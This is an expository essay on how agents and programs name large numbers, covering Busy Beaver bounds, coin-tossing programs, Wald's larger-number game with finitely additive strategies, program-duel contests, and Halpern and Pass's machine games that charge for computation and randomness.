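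Except with negligible probability, an agent that tosses coins can't name a larger number than the best slightly longer program that doesn't use them. This limits what coins add in terms of program length, but a few extra bits can raise the Busy Beaver bound enormously, so coins could still make the number itself much larger. It doesn't limit expected utility either, since Wei Dai's procedure satisfies the limit and still has an infinite mean.

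If naming t has utility 1 − 1/t, some fixed number is always better than a random draw. A program without coins can find such a number by trying the coin-tossing program P on different sequences of tosses until a run halts. If that run has probability p and names x, P's expected utility is at most 1 − p/x, so naming any number above x/p is better. Wei Dai's procedure, for example, names 1 if the first toss is tails, which has probability 1/2. Naming 3 is therefore better, with a utility of 0.667 against 0.474. A bounded agent can thus do better by replacing the coins with a slightly longer program.

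Coins matter much more to an agent with a fixed memory. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that someone in Hell who loses count could ask God for a large number of dice. The person leaves if they all come up 1 and otherwise starts counting again, which requires very little memory.

A deterministic agent with ten bits of memory must halt within about 1,024 steps or not at all. An agent with the same memory and a coin can count consecutive heads, start again after each tail, and stop when the count reaches 1,000. It halts almost surely, after about 2 × 10^301 tosses on average.

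Fixed memory also limits the expected utility of a coin-tossing agent whose utility equals its waiting time. Suppose the agent has S possible states and tosses the coin once per step. From any state in which it can still halt, some sequence of at most S tosses makes it halt, so it has at least a 2^−S chance of halting within the next S tosses. If it halts almost surely, its average wait is therefore at most S × 2^S tosses, or about 1.8 × 10^311 with ten bits of memory. The agent has finitely many possible rules, each with a finite expected utility, so one of them is best. Wei Dai's infinite mean requires memory without a fixed limit, which Omega provides by supplying more paper.

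### Accepting a real risk of never halting

The search behind the first ceiling can stop because P's outputs have a total probability of 1. An agent that accepts a real chance of never halting can produce far larger numbers by using coin tosses to generate the program it runs.

Suppose the agent tosses coins to write a program one bit at a time, in a language where every program marks its own end, and then runs the program. Each k-bit program comes up with probability 2^−k, including the one with the largest output. So for every k, the agent has at least a 2^−k chance of matching the record for k-bit programs. No almost-surely halting program can do this for every k, because the number N in its ceiling is a computable function of k, and the record eventually outgrows every computable function.

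Leonid Levin proved that, up to a constant factor, this kind of draw gives every number the highest probability that any coin-tossing program can. Roughly, if another program of n bits outputs x with probability q, the first tosses have about a 2^−n chance of spelling out that program, which can then use the tosses that follow. The agent therefore outputs x with a probability of at least about 2^−n × q.

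Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, proves that the smallest number this draw exceeds with probability below 2^−k is at most BB(k + c) for some constant c. The proof uses an algorithm that tracks outputs as they appear and keeps a provisional ceiling. Whenever the outputs found above that ceiling have a combined probability of more than 2^−k, the algorithm raises the ceiling above every output so far. Each replacement therefore puts more than 2^−k of probability between the old ceiling and the new one, so there can be at most 2^k replacements. The last ceiling is high enough, and k bits are enough to specify which one is last.

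Those k bits account for the difference between the two ceilings. If the program halts almost surely, the search can detect when it has gone far enough. Otherwise, it cannot detect whether another replacement is still to come. The same argument works for any n-bit coin-tossing program that might never halt, which gives the last row of this table. Each c in the table is a fixed number of bits.

| Program of n bits | Bound that its output exceeds with probability at most 2^−k |
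|---|---|
| No coins, halts | BB(n), never exceeded |
| Coins, always halts | BB(n + c), never exceeded |
| Coins, halts almost surely | BB(n + 2 log₂ k + c) |
| Coins, may never halt | about BB(n + k + 2 log₂ k + c) |

The random draw comes close to its upper limit. Andreev proves that self-delimiting programs, whose record the draw can match, need only slightly more than log₂ k extra bits, plus a constant, to equal the record for ordinary k-bit programs. With probability 2^−1,000,000, the agent therefore reaches the Busy Beaver bound for a million bits, to within a few dozen bits plus the constant.

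It is less clear that the agent should want this. If its utility is the number it names, Wei Dai's procedure has infinite expected utility. If its utility is only the number of zeros, the procedure has an expected utility of 1, while naming 1,000 outright gives 3. But the agent can make its expected utility infinite again, without any real risk of running forever, by writing 10^j zeros after j heads. A similar change works for any computable utility that rises without limit.

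Drawing a random program gives infinite expected utility for all these utility functions at once, because the record outputs grow faster than any computable function. That would be a useful hedge for an agent that didn't know its own utility function, but an agent that knows its utility function can instead write a suitable program that almost surely halts. If utility is bounded, the risk of never halting is just a loss. If never halting has a utility of −∞, any positive chance of it outweighs every finite gain.

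### What coins cannot compute

The random draw can outdo every computable function. However, *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (de Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro, 1956) proved that fair coins don't let a machine produce any definite infinite set or sequence that an ordinary machine can't.

Their machine reads coin tosses and prints symbols, possibly forever. They considered two standards for whether it can list a given set. The stricter one requires a positive probability that the machine prints exactly that set. The looser one requires it to print each member with probability above 1/2 and each non-member with probability at most 1/2. They proved that the two standards allow the same sets. If the coin's probability of heads is a computable number, as 1/2 is, an ordinary machine can list all of these sets.

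When the coin is fair and the looser standard applies, the ordinary machine tries all sequences of tosses in parallel. For each symbol, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that have produced it, and prints the symbol once the total passes 1/2. If a coin-tossing machine meets the stricter standard, some opening sequence of tosses raises its probability of printing exactly the right set above 1/2. With those tosses built in, the machine also meets the looser standard.

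No program with a fair coin has a positive probability of listing BB(n) correctly for every n. If one did, an ordinary program could list the same values and so compute the Busy Beaver function. Nor can a coin-tossing program have, for every n, a better than even chance of outputting a number at least as large as BB(n). If one did, an ordinary program could try sequences of tosses until those on which the coin-tossing program halted had a total probability above 1/2, then take the largest output. At least one of the outputs would be at least BB(n), so the ordinary program would compute an upper bound on BB, which is impossible.

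A program can easily have a positive chance of naming BB(n) for one particular n by guessing at random. The theorem sets no limit on such finite tasks and, as its authors noted, does not show how quickly or simply a machine with coins can perform them. For an agent naming a single number, the relevant limit is the ceiling on randomising.

In *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, a set of slides on the 1956 paper, Phillips ends by objecting that the result seems to be nonsense. A fair coin tossed forever almost certainly produces a sequence that no program can compute, so a machine that copies out its tosses does something an ordinary machine can't. But the theorem concerns results that someone could ask for in advance. The copying machine produces a different sequence each time, and its probability of producing any sequence specified in advance is 0, as Phillips correctly says earlier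 in the slides about printing any particular set.

The restriction to computable odds is necessary. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is a number whose binary digits no program can compute. A machine can estimate those digits from the proportion of heads, and one of the paper's examples uses the first 100^s tosses to estimate the sth digit. If the digits encoded which Turing machines halt, a machine could learn with high probability whether a given one halts by tossing the coin enough times. The agent would then be getting information from the coin that it couldn't have computed itself. It couldn't verify this by tossing the coin, because any finite record of heads and tails is also consistent with a computable probability.

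## Naming the larger number against an opponent

An agent with a rival only needs to name a larger number than its rival does. In 1945 the mathematician Abraham Wald described a game in which two players each name a whole number without seeing the other's. The player with the larger number gains 1 and the other loses 1. If the numbers are equal, neither gains anything.

No number is best, because n + 1 does at least as well as n against anything the opponent could name, and does better if the opponent names n or n + 1. As in the 1 − r game, unbounded utility does not cause this, since the only possible payoffs are 1, 0 and −1.

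### No value in ordinary mixed strategies

Game theorists usually deal with such contests by letting each player randomise. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both players have finitely many options and one player's gain is always the other's loss, the game has a value v. Player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of at least v, and player 2 can stop player 1 from averaging more than v. In rock-paper-scissors v is 0, and each player can secure it by choosing each option with probability 1/3.

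Wald's game has no value if the players use countably additive distributions. Whatever distribution player 1 uses, there is some N that its draws exceed at most 1 per cent of the time. If player 2 names N + 1, player 1 loses at least 99 per cent of the time and averages at most −0.98. By naming a larger number still, player 2 can push this average as close to −1 as it likes. So player 1 cannot guarantee an average above −1, the payoff for losing every time. By the same argument, player 2 cannot guarantee keeping player 1's average below 1. The value would therefore have to be both −1 and 1.

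Accepting a small margin ε, which worked for a lone agent with bounded utility, doesn't help either. Once both players have chosen their distributions, each could win almost every time by switching to a large enough number. Since their payoffs add up to 0, at least one averages 0 or less and would gain almost 1 by switching. Wald also showed that approximate solutions exist if one player has only finitely many options. If player 2 can't go above 100, for example, player 1 wins by naming 101.

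### Weight beyond every number

The proof relies on countable additivity, which ensures that any distribution over the whole numbers has an N that its draws rarely exceed. A finitely additive distribution may have no such N. It gives every set of options a probability, with 1 for the set of all options, and the probability of the union of finitely many sets that don't overlap is the sum of their probabilities. This may fail for infinitely many sets.

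Each whole number can therefore have probability 0. Every finite set then also has probability 0, so for every N, the chance of drawing a number greater than N is 1. In *A general definition of perfect equilibrium*, Flesch, Kops and colleagues (2025) call such a distribution diffuse. Every finitely additive distribution on the whole numbers is a weighted average of a diffuse part and a countably additive part, and this split is unique.

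Distributions of this kind give a lone agent an exact optimum. Sudhir's agent receives t for choosing any t below 1, but nothing for choosing t = 1. Suppose it uses a distribution that, for every ε > 0, gives probability 1 to the values of t strictly between 1 − ε and 1. Its expected utility is then at least 1 − ε for every such ε and can't be more than 1, so it is exactly 1, the supremum that no single option reaches. If t represents a date, the agent is certain to spend its resource at some finite time and, for every N, certain to wait more than N years first.

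*All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) describes this as choosing "just under" a value. An agent limited to countably additive distributions can move t ever closer to 1, but the limit of those choices is t = 1, which has utility 0. The finitely additive limit keeps the information that t was always below 1.

The earlier proof that randomising always leaves the average below the supremum relied on countable additivity, so it doesn't apply here. This agent always falls short of the supremum, but for every k its chance of falling short by more than 1/k is 0.

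Some diffuse distributions give every set of whole numbers the same probability as the set formed by adding 1 to each of its members. Adding 1 to every draw then leaves the distribution unchanged, even though each number is larger. If the agent prefers the larger draws, it prefers a strategy to that same strategy, which is the conflict in Christiano's first result. To treat the distribution as a best choice, the agent has to reject Christiano's dominance principle for infinite lists.

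The optimum also depends on utility being bounded. If the agent's utility is the number it names, its expected utility under a diffuse distribution is greater than every N and therefore infinite, so the agent must again rank infinite gambles. Khan and colleagues assume bounded payoffs throughout because some bound is needed to exclude problems like the St Petersburg game.

### A distribution that no program can sample

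No coin-tossing program can draw from a diffuse distribution. If a program outputs a number after k tosses, that sequence of tosses has probability 2^−k, so the number has at least that probability, but a diffuse distribution gives it probability 0. A program that never outputs anything avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't draw a number. The same argument rules out sampling the distribution just under t = 1.

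A program can imitate the distribution for any finite list of yes-or-no questions about the number, such as whether it is even and whether it exceeds 10^100. The possible answers divide the whole numbers into finitely many groups. The program takes one number from each group and picks among them at random, giving each number the probability of its group. Every answer then has the right probability, but only for the questions on the list. If the only question is whether the number exceeds 10^100, the program can name 10^100 + 1, and an opponent can then beat it by naming 10^100 + 2.

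The distributions are also hard to specify. A natural starting point is the share of the numbers up to n that belong to a given set, as n grows. This share approaches 1/2 for the even numbers, but it never settles for numbers whose first digit is 1. It is about 5/9 at n = 1,999, 1/9 at n = 9,999 and about 5/9 again at n = 19,999.

In *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies*, Capraro (2011) starts from shares like these, taken over all integers, including negative ones. He extends them to the remaining sets with the Hahn–Banach theorem and uses another theorem to ensure that adding 1 to every number in a set does not change its probability. These theorems guarantee that suitable probabilities exist without specifying them. An agent with such a distribution could not calculate its chance of naming a number that starts with 1.

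This may not matter much for a lone agent, which loses almost nothing by settling for t = 1 − ε, but an agent that approximates in a game can lose everything.

### Who wins depends on the order of averaging

Suppose both players in Wald's game use diffuse distributions and choose independently. To find player 1's expected payoff, we can hold its number x fixed and average over player 2's number first. Player 2's number is greater than x with probability 1, so player 1 gets −1. This is true for every x, so averaging over x also gives −1. If we instead hold player 2's number fixed and average over player 1's number first, the same reasoning gives 1.

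Fubini's theorem guarantees that the two orders of integration give the same expected payoff when payoffs are bounded and the distributions are countably additive, but not when the distributions are only finitely additive. If the players choose independently, the probability that player 1's number is in one set and player 2's is in another is the product of the separate probabilities. These products determine the probability of any finite combination of such events. But "player 1's number is larger" is not a finite combination of them, so the two players' distributions do not determine its probability.

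David Heath and William Sudderth showed in 1972 that the game has a value once we fix the order in which we average over the two players' numbers. The rules treat both players alike, but this order decides who wins. Capraro reports that the advantage goes to the "internal" player, the one whose number we average over first. That player is in the position of someone who moves second after seeing the other's number.

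The mathematician Samuel Karlin had overlooked this in 1950, when he claimed that finitely additive strategies solve every two-player zero-sum game in which both players choose a number from 0 to 1 and the payoffs are bounded and measurable. According to Khan and colleagues, Elena Yanovskaya traced the error in 1970 to an implicit use of Fubini's theorem and argued that Karlin's result instead concerns games in which one player moves first and the other responds.

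The players also can't each use the order that suits their own decision. A player deciding what to name would naturally consider each of its numbers in turn and average over the opponent's possible choices. In Wald's game, both players would then expect −1, although their payoffs must add up to 0. Khan and colleagues construct a variant of the game in which the players' best responses, calculated this way, give the same impossible result.

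### Fixing the payoff by a rule

Yanovskaya and later Jürgen Kindler tried to repair the game by assigning a fixed payoff whenever the two orders give different results (Capraro and Scarsini, 2018, *Existence of equilibria in countable games*). If that payoff is 0, Wald's game is fair, but only because of the added rule.

Capraro restricts the players' strategies instead. He first fixes a finitely additive distribution on the integers that is unaffected by adding 1, and calls it a loading. The players may use only the loading and other strategies for which the two orders of averaging agree. A loading can give the positive integers any probability s from 0 to 1, and the value of the game is 2s − 1. Capraro considers it natural to use a loading that treats positive and negative integers alike, which makes s equal to 1/2 and the value 0.

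The idea works if the players can also name negative integers. A player using the symmetric loading names a number above any fixed number half the time and below it half the time, so both orders give 0. The restriction rules out putting all the weight on the positive integers, even though the larger number wins, because if one player did so, the two orders would give 1 and 0.

In Wald's game, the players can name only whole numbers, so Capraro moves the weight on the negative integers to the corresponding positive ones. This gives each player a diffuse distribution on the whole numbers. But for two such distributions, the orders of integration give 1 and −1, so the proposed solution seems to violate Capraro's condition for allowed strategies.

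Capraro and Scarsini allow every finitely additive strategy and take a weighted average of the two orders, following a method that Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published in 1996. Let w be the weight on the order that favours player 1. If both players use diffuse distributions, player 1's expected payoff is 2w − 1. Neither player can gain by switching to another distribution, because each already wins for certain in the order that favours it and loses in the other order whatever it does.

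These strategies are an equilibrium for every w, but w determines who benefits. Equal weights make the game fair, as if a referee tossed a coin to decide which player may see the other's number before choosing. This is a reasonable way to treat the players alike, but it changes the game, since in Wald's version neither player sees the other's number.

The payoff also jumps when a player approximates its strategy. If player 2's distribution is diffuse, player 1 is certain to lose whether it names 10, a million, or 10^100. Its payoff stays at −1 however large the number is, and never approaches 2w − 1. Capraro and Scarsini work through a similar case in which a player gets 1 from every approximation and 0 in the limit. So a player that can only approximate a diffuse distribution can't count on a payoff close to that of the distribution itself.

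### An equilibrium for every bounded game

Khan and colleagues avoid choosing an order by allowing any joint distribution that respects independence in the limited sense above. Such a distribution is an equilibrium if no player would gain by switching to a single option. They prove that every game with bounded payoffs has such an equilibrium, however many players and options there are.

For finitely many players, the proof starts from John Nash's theorem that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium. It restricts each player to a finite set of options, finds an equilibrium of that smaller game, and keeps enlarging the sets so that they eventually include any given option. The finitely additive distributions form a compact set, so the equilibria of the smaller games must cluster around at least one limit. Any option a player might switch to belongs to every set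 from some point on. Switching to it does not benefit the player in those smaller games, so the same holds in the limit.

The theorem is most informative when ordinary strategies almost work. In one of the paper's examples, customers are spread evenly along a street of length 1 and go to the nearer of two shops. Shop 1 must locate between 0 and 0.8, and shop 2 between 0.8 and 1. Shop 2 does best at 0.8. Shop 1's share of the customers then approaches 0.8 as it moves closer to shop 2, but if it locates at 0.8, the shops split the customers equally. Like Sudhir's agent, shop 1 therefore has no best choice. In the finitely additive equilibrium, it locates just under 0.8, and the shops attract 0.8 and 0.2 of the customers.

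Wald's game has no approximate equilibrium to start from, and the theorem determines much less here. Khan and colleagues show that any two diffuse distributions form an equilibrium, whatever their joint distribution. If player 1 switched to a single number, it would lose for certain to player 2's diffuse distribution and get −1, the lowest possible payoff, so switching can't help. Player 1's payoff r can therefore be anything from −1 to 1, and player 2 receives −r.

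The test of switching to a single option is also weak. Suppose each player tosses a coin, names 1 on tails and draws from a diffuse distribution on heads, and suppose their payoffs average 0 when both toss heads. Each player's overall average is then 0. Naming any single number above 1 wins half the time and loses half the time, so it also averages 0, and the strategies count as an equilibrium under this test. But naming 1 is plainly a mistake, which a player could avoid by always drawing from the diffuse distribution. With countably additive strategies, a player that can't gain by switching to any single option can't gain by switching to a mixture of them either, but this inference fails for diffuse distributions.

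Khan and colleagues defend their test by arguing that a switch to another finitely additive distribution has no definite payoff until someone specifies the limit that produces it. They also identify a smaller class of equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite games. This class excludes the coin-tossing example, because in a finite game a player does better by always naming the largest number allowed.

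In Wald's game, the only results that are limits of finite games are a certain win for player 1, a certain loss, and a tie. If each player has a finite list of numbers, each should name the largest one on their list. The player with the larger maximum wins, and equal maxima tie. This is true however long the lists become, so it also holds in the limit. Khan and colleagues suggest that either the players are equally good at naming large integers, or one of them is better.

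Khan and colleagues find a similar dependence in a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957. Two players each divide one unit of force between two battlefields, and player 2 already has half a unit in the second. If the finite versions of the game give both players the same list of possible divisions, the game is worth 0.4 to player 1 on Sion and Wolfe's scale. If player 2's list comes closer to an even split without reaching it, the game is worth 1/3. They conclude that an infinite game is incomplete until someone specifies the large finite games it stands for. In Wald's game, this means specifying which player can name larger numbers.

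### Limits on program length

If the players are programs, the largest number each can name depends on its length. Suppose player 1 can submit any program of up to m bits and player 2 any program of up to n bits. Their largest numbers are then BB(m) and BB(n), the Busy Beaver bounds for those lengths. Each player should submit the program that outputs its largest number, because that program wins whenever any of the player's other programs would. Player 1 wins if its limit exceeds player 2's by enough bits to add 1 to another program's output. If the limits are equal, the players tie.

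These are the three results that still hold in Wald's game as limits of finite games. The program model explains why each list of numbers is finite and why one may be longer than the other, but it only describes the result between ideal players. No general method finds the best program of a given length, so a player allowed a longer program can still lose to a rival that has found a better one. It will certainly lose if its own program never halts and the rival's does.

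Tossing coins helps very little against an opponent who is allowed a slightly longer program. Only the chance of winning matters in this contest, and the ceiling on randomising implies that a coin-tossing program that halts almost surely has a negligible chance of naming a larger number than the best slightly longer deterministic program.

Wald's game does not set the allowances m and n. If the players can choose them without any penalty for length, each wants the longer program, so they are playing Wald's game again with program lengths in place of numbers.

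### Armstrong's duel with Mrs X

Armstrong proposed a version of this contest in *Higher than the most high*, as an example that does not require comparing infinite expectations. Omega asks the agent and a Mrs X to each name an integer in private. Whoever names the higher integer gets 1 unit of utility, and the other gets nothing. Omega makes up for any utility they lose while deciding, so they can take as long as they like. The first to answer receives the unit immediately, but loses it if the other later names a higher number.

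Unlike the players in Wald's game, the agent and Mrs X can fail to answer. If only one of them ever answers, that player keeps the 1. If neither does, neither gets anything.

Armstrong points out that a strategy with an infinite mean isn't enough here. If the agent uses Wei Dai's procedure of adding a zero for every head, and Mrs X names 10^20 + 1, the agent needs at least 21 heads before the first tail to win. The chance of that is about 1 in 2 million. Armstrong concludes that there is no best strategy, and that each player will try to compute the best one it can without falling into an endless loop.

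A player should accept more risk of looping against a stronger rival. It scores 0 whether it answers too low or never answers, so a player that expects to lose with a program it knows will halt gives up very little by running a more ambitious one. Suppose its safe program has a 10 per cent chance of beating Mrs X. It should prefer a program that has an even chance of halting and, if it halts, a 90 per cent chance of beating her, because its overall chance of winning is then 45 per cent. A player that expects to win has more to lose if its program loops, so it has reason to choose one with a proof that it halts.

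The result also depends on what counts as naming a number. One commenter asked whether a player could answer with the largest number that Omega could calculate. The commenters eventually concluded that a player may use a compact notation for repeated powers but may not name a Busy Beaver number, because the player would then be relying on Omega's hypercomputation to work out the number. Another commenter would accept only a program, in a specified language, that prints a string of symbols as long as the intended number. This would exclude answers such as "the number my opponent chose plus one". If both players gave that answer, each number would have to be 1 more than the other.

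### Programs that read their rivals

*A Series of Increasingly Perverse and Destructive Games*, a LessWrong post from February 2013, describes more contests based on Armstrong's duel. In the first, Omega kidnaps three programmers and has each write a program. Omega runs the programs on a machine that can solve the halting problem, and treats the output of any program that never halts as 0. The programmer whose program outputs the largest number goes free, and the other two die. If there is a tie, all three die.

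One commenter thought this contest would be most interesting if Omega limited the length of the programs and the players had only ordinary computers, so that each player had to get as close to BB(n) as it could. But if all three players found the best program, they would tie and die. Flipping coins to choose a number wouldn't help, because the largest available number wins whenever a lower one would, so aiming lower never improves a player's chances. At least one player can survive only because the players are not all perfect, or not all equal.

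In the second contest, each program receives the text of the other two. The obvious strategy is to run both rivals and output the sum of their outputs plus 1, which beats them both. According to the post, if everyone does this, each program waits for the others and none ever halts. One commenter noticed that a player who ignores the rivals' programs can then win. The result depends on how many of the three players run their rivals' programs.

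| Players who run their rivals and add 1 | Players who name their own number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | The largest number wins |
| 1 | 2 | The copier wins |
| 2 | 1 | The copiers never halt, and the third player wins |
| 3 | 0 | Nobody halts, and everyone dies |

The commenter suspected there might be an interesting equilibrium. There is one if players can only copy or name their own numbers, and are equally good at naming numbers. Suppose each player copies with probability q. A copier survives if both rivals name their own numbers, which has probability (1 − q)². A player who names its own number survives if both rivals copy, which has probability q². If neither rival copies, that player survives a third of the time. The two strategies do equally well when q is about 0.45. Each player then survives about 30 per cent of the time, and all three die about 9 per cent of the time.

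A program can do better by checking its rivals' text before deciding. It can copy if both rivals name their own numbers, and name its own number if both copy. It therefore wins in both cases where one of the simple strategies would win without luck. If the other players' programs also check, each program's choice depends on the others' choices, and the programs could again loop forever.

Another commenter suggested limiting the simulation. The program first computes a huge number R without reading its rivals' code, then runs each rival for at most R steps. If a rival hasn't finished, the program substitutes R for the innermost unfinished calculation and works out the rival's output. It returns the largest value found, though it would need to add something to avoid a tie. The commenter argued that if everyone does this, the player with the largest R wins, just as if the programs couldn't read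 each other's code.

The commenter also claimed that this program beats any naive strategy, but it loses to a single copier. Because the limited simulation always ends, the copier can run it to the end and add 1. Any program that is guaranteed to halt has this weakness against a rival that can read it.

With only two players, the copier can't lose to any program. If the rival's program halts, the copier outputs a larger number, and if it doesn't, neither program outputs a number. If both players submit copiers, both programs run forever, and neither player could have won by submitting something else.

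## Charging for computation and for randomness

Players in these contests can run their programs without charge, although some have a limit on program length. Game theorists have modelled players as machines since the 1980s, sometimes limiting the machines and sometimes charging players for them. Charging for computation changes which programs are worth running, and charging for coin tosses can leave a game without any equilibrium, even when each player has only three moves.

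### Players as automata

Much of the early work concerned the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Halpern and Pass's version, both get 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both players know that there are exactly N rounds, they should defect in the last one, because cooperation can no longer be rewarded in a later round. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Yet people in experiments often cooperate.

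In 1985 Abraham Neyman limited each player to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape, and showed that cooperation can then be an equilibrium. A simple example is tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until round N and then defect, which gains 2. But an automaton with fewer than N states can't wait until round N to defect for the first time, because while its opponent keeps cooperating, it must return to an earlier state by then and repeat what it did there. If it defects earlier, it gains 2 but loses at least 6 in the next round, when its opponent copies the defection.

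Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson (1986) gave the players Turing machines with a limited number of states but unlimited time and tape. They found that nearly full cooperation can still be an equilibrium, even though such machines can record the whole history of the game.

Ariel Rubinstein, also in 1986, let players choose automata of any size but assumed they prefer smaller ones. Each player wants the highest average payoff in an endlessly repeated game and, among the automata that achieve it, prefers the one with the fewest states. Rubinstein found that steady cooperation then breaks down. If both players always cooperate, neither automaton uses its states for punishing a defector. Either player can drop those states by switching to a one-state automaton that always cooperates, but the opponent then does better by defecting. Even the slightest preference for smaller automata can therefore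 undermine cooperation, although a limit on their size can make it possible.

### Machine games

Halpern and Pass extend Rubinstein's approach to Turing machines. In a machine game, each player picks a machine, possibly a randomized one, to choose their move. A complexity function assigns a whole number to each machine on each input, which can represent running time, memory, program size, or the effort of replacing a familiar program. Each player's utility depends on the players' private information, the moves, and the complexities of all the machines. As in ordinary games, the machines form an equilibrium if no player gains by switching to a different one.

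A player's utility can depend on its rivals' complexities because speed sometimes matters only relative to a rival. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) gives the example of the quiz show *Jeopardy*, where a contestant who thinks longer is more likely to be right but may press the buzzer after a rival does.

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) allowed only machines that halt with probability 1. The later version of the model drops this restriction.

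A charge for program length can give a lone agent a best choice, but only if its utility is bounded. Suppose the agent in the 1 − r game loses 0.001 for each bit of its program. Any program longer than 1,000 bits gives it a negative payoff, so only finitely many programs are worth considering, and one of them is best. If the agent instead receives whatever number it names, no computable charge for length is high enough, because the Busy Beaver bound grows faster than any such charge.

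### Is this number prime?

Halpern and Pass introduce computing costs with a one-player game. The player sees a random odd number with n binary digits and can either say whether it is prime or pass. A correct answer earns 2 dollars, a wrong one loses 1,000 dollars, and passing earns 1 dollar. If computation is free, the player should always work out the answer. Halpern and Pass expect that most people would pass when n is large, because the computation would cost more than the extra dollar. Guessing rarely makes sense, because answering beats passing only if the player is more than 99.9 per cent sure.

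In a more exact version, the number lies between 2^100 and 2^101, and running a program for two or more units of time reduces the payoff by 2. Printing a fixed answer takes one unit, but testing the number takes longer, so a player who tests it ends up with 2 − 2 = 0. Always answering "composite" (not prime) avoids the deduction, but about 3 per cent of the odd numbers in this range are prime, so the average payoff is about −27. The player should therefore pass.

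For any particular number, however, one of the two programs that print a fixed answer earns 2, but the player can't tell which one without running the test and being charged for it. In ordinary game theory, a strategy that is best on average is also best for each piece of private information the player has some chance of receiving. This fails in machine games because making the answer depend on the information reduces the player's payoff.

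Passing stops being the best choice as the numbers grow, because primes become rarer. Above about 2,900 binary digits, fewer than 1 in 1,002 odd numbers is prime, and a player who always answers "composite" averages more than 1. The example still shows that a correct answer can be worth less than the computation it requires, but for very large n the alternative that takes little computation is to guess "composite" rather than pass.

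Charging for time can also make randomising useful. Some primality tests toss coins and have a tiny chance of error, but run much faster in practice than tests without coins. Halpern and Pass suggest that if only a coin-tossing test fits within the running time allowed without charge, a randomising program could do strictly better than every deterministic one. In ordinary theory this can't happen, because a random choice among strategies does no better on average than the best of them. Their suggestion also seems to need a charge for program size. Without one, the player could build a favourable sequence of tosses into the program, which would then run just as fast and do at least as well on average.

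### Rock-paper-scissors with a charge for coins

In Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Using a deterministic program subtracts 1 from a player's payoff, and using a program that randomises subtracts 2. Without these deductions, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3.

With these charges, it is no longer an equilibrium for both players to randomise evenly. Each player averages 0 from the game and is charged 2, so its utility is −2. A player that always plays rock also averages 0 against an evenly randomising opponent but is charged only 1, so switching to always playing rock gains a player 1.

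The same reasoning rules out every other way of randomising. Whatever the opponent does, the average result of a randomising program is a weighted average of the results of rock, paper and scissors. At least one of these moves does as well as the average, and playing it outright saves 1. So neither player would randomise in an equilibrium. Two deterministic programs can't be an equilibrium either, because if they draw, either player could win by changing its move, and if one wins, the loser could do the same. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

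Halpern and Pass (2018) point out that any positive charge for randomising has this effect. The size of the charge still limits how far the players are from an equilibrium. If the charge is 0.001, two players who both randomise evenly can each gain at most 0.001 by switching to another strategy.

An equilibrium can also fail to exist without a direct charge for coin tosses. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and each later step carries a charge. A program can choose evenly among three moves by tossing a coin twice, assigning one move to each of three results, and starting again if both tosses are tails. But it has no maximum running time, so it sometimes exceeds the free steps. A deterministic reply does at least as well and never incurs the charge, so no player in equilibrium would risk exceeding the limit. Programs that always finish within the limit can't produce probabilities of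 exactly 1/3, and the opponent can exploit any other odds.

In practice, this second failure hardly matters. A player could stop after 10,000 tosses and play rock if all were tails. An opponent that always played paper would then gain an average of 2^−10,000 per game.

### What restores the equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary rock-paper-scissors because players can randomise without a charge. If a player who always plays rock starts playing paper one time in a million, its average payoff changes very little. With Halpern and Pass's charge, its utility falls by a whole unit as soon as it randomises at all. Nash's proof doesn't cover utilities that jump like this. A similar drop at t = 1 leaves Sudhir's agent without a best option.

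Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if the game is computable and all computation, including randomising, is free. A game is computable if programs can calculate its payoffs and probabilities to any desired accuracy. They also assume finitely many possible pieces of private information and a limit on the length of each machine's output.

The proof starts from the fact that there are finitely many possible inputs and moves, so the machine game corresponds to an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. That equilibrium might use probabilities that no program can produce, but there is always one that uses only computable probabilities. This is because the conditions for an equilibrium form a finite list of polynomial inequalities with computable coefficients, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg implies that if such a list has a solution,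 it has one in computable numbers. A coin-tossing program can then choose moves with these probabilities, since it can produce any distribution that a program can calculate.

The theorem has to allow programs that could run forever, provided they halt with probability 1. If programs had to halt on every possible run, even rock-paper-scissors would have no equilibrium. The theorem also has to limit output length, because otherwise players could play Wald's game, which has no equilibrium in ordinary mixed strategies.

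A second theorem shows that an equilibrium exists even when players are charged for computation, as long as randomising is free. Each player starts with a finite set of deterministic machines and may pick one at random, paying only for the machine picked. The expected cost of a random choice is then the average of the machines' costs, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility therefore changes continuously with those probabilities, and Nash's theorem applies to the choice of machine. In these games, an equilibrium can fail to exist only when players are charged for randomising.

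The resources needed to randomise depend on the player. A computer with a hardware source of random bits needs very few, but people randomise badly. Halpern and Pass cite a 2001 study by Mark Walker and John Wooders, who found that professional tennis players switch the direction of their serves too often. It may also be that nobody randomises. On a view that Halpern and Pass take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, each player uses a definite program, and the probabilities describe what the other players believe about it.

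### Can costs explain too much?

Halpern and Pass also use charges for computation to explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, N. Their machines receive the opponent's last move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory, but defecting only in the last round requires keeping track of the round number. If each round counts for δ times as much as the one before, that defection gains only 2δ^N. A memory charge of at least that much makes tit for tat an equilibrium when δ is between 0.5 and 1 and N is greater than 2. With 100 rounds and δ = 0.9, a charge of about 0.00005 is enough.

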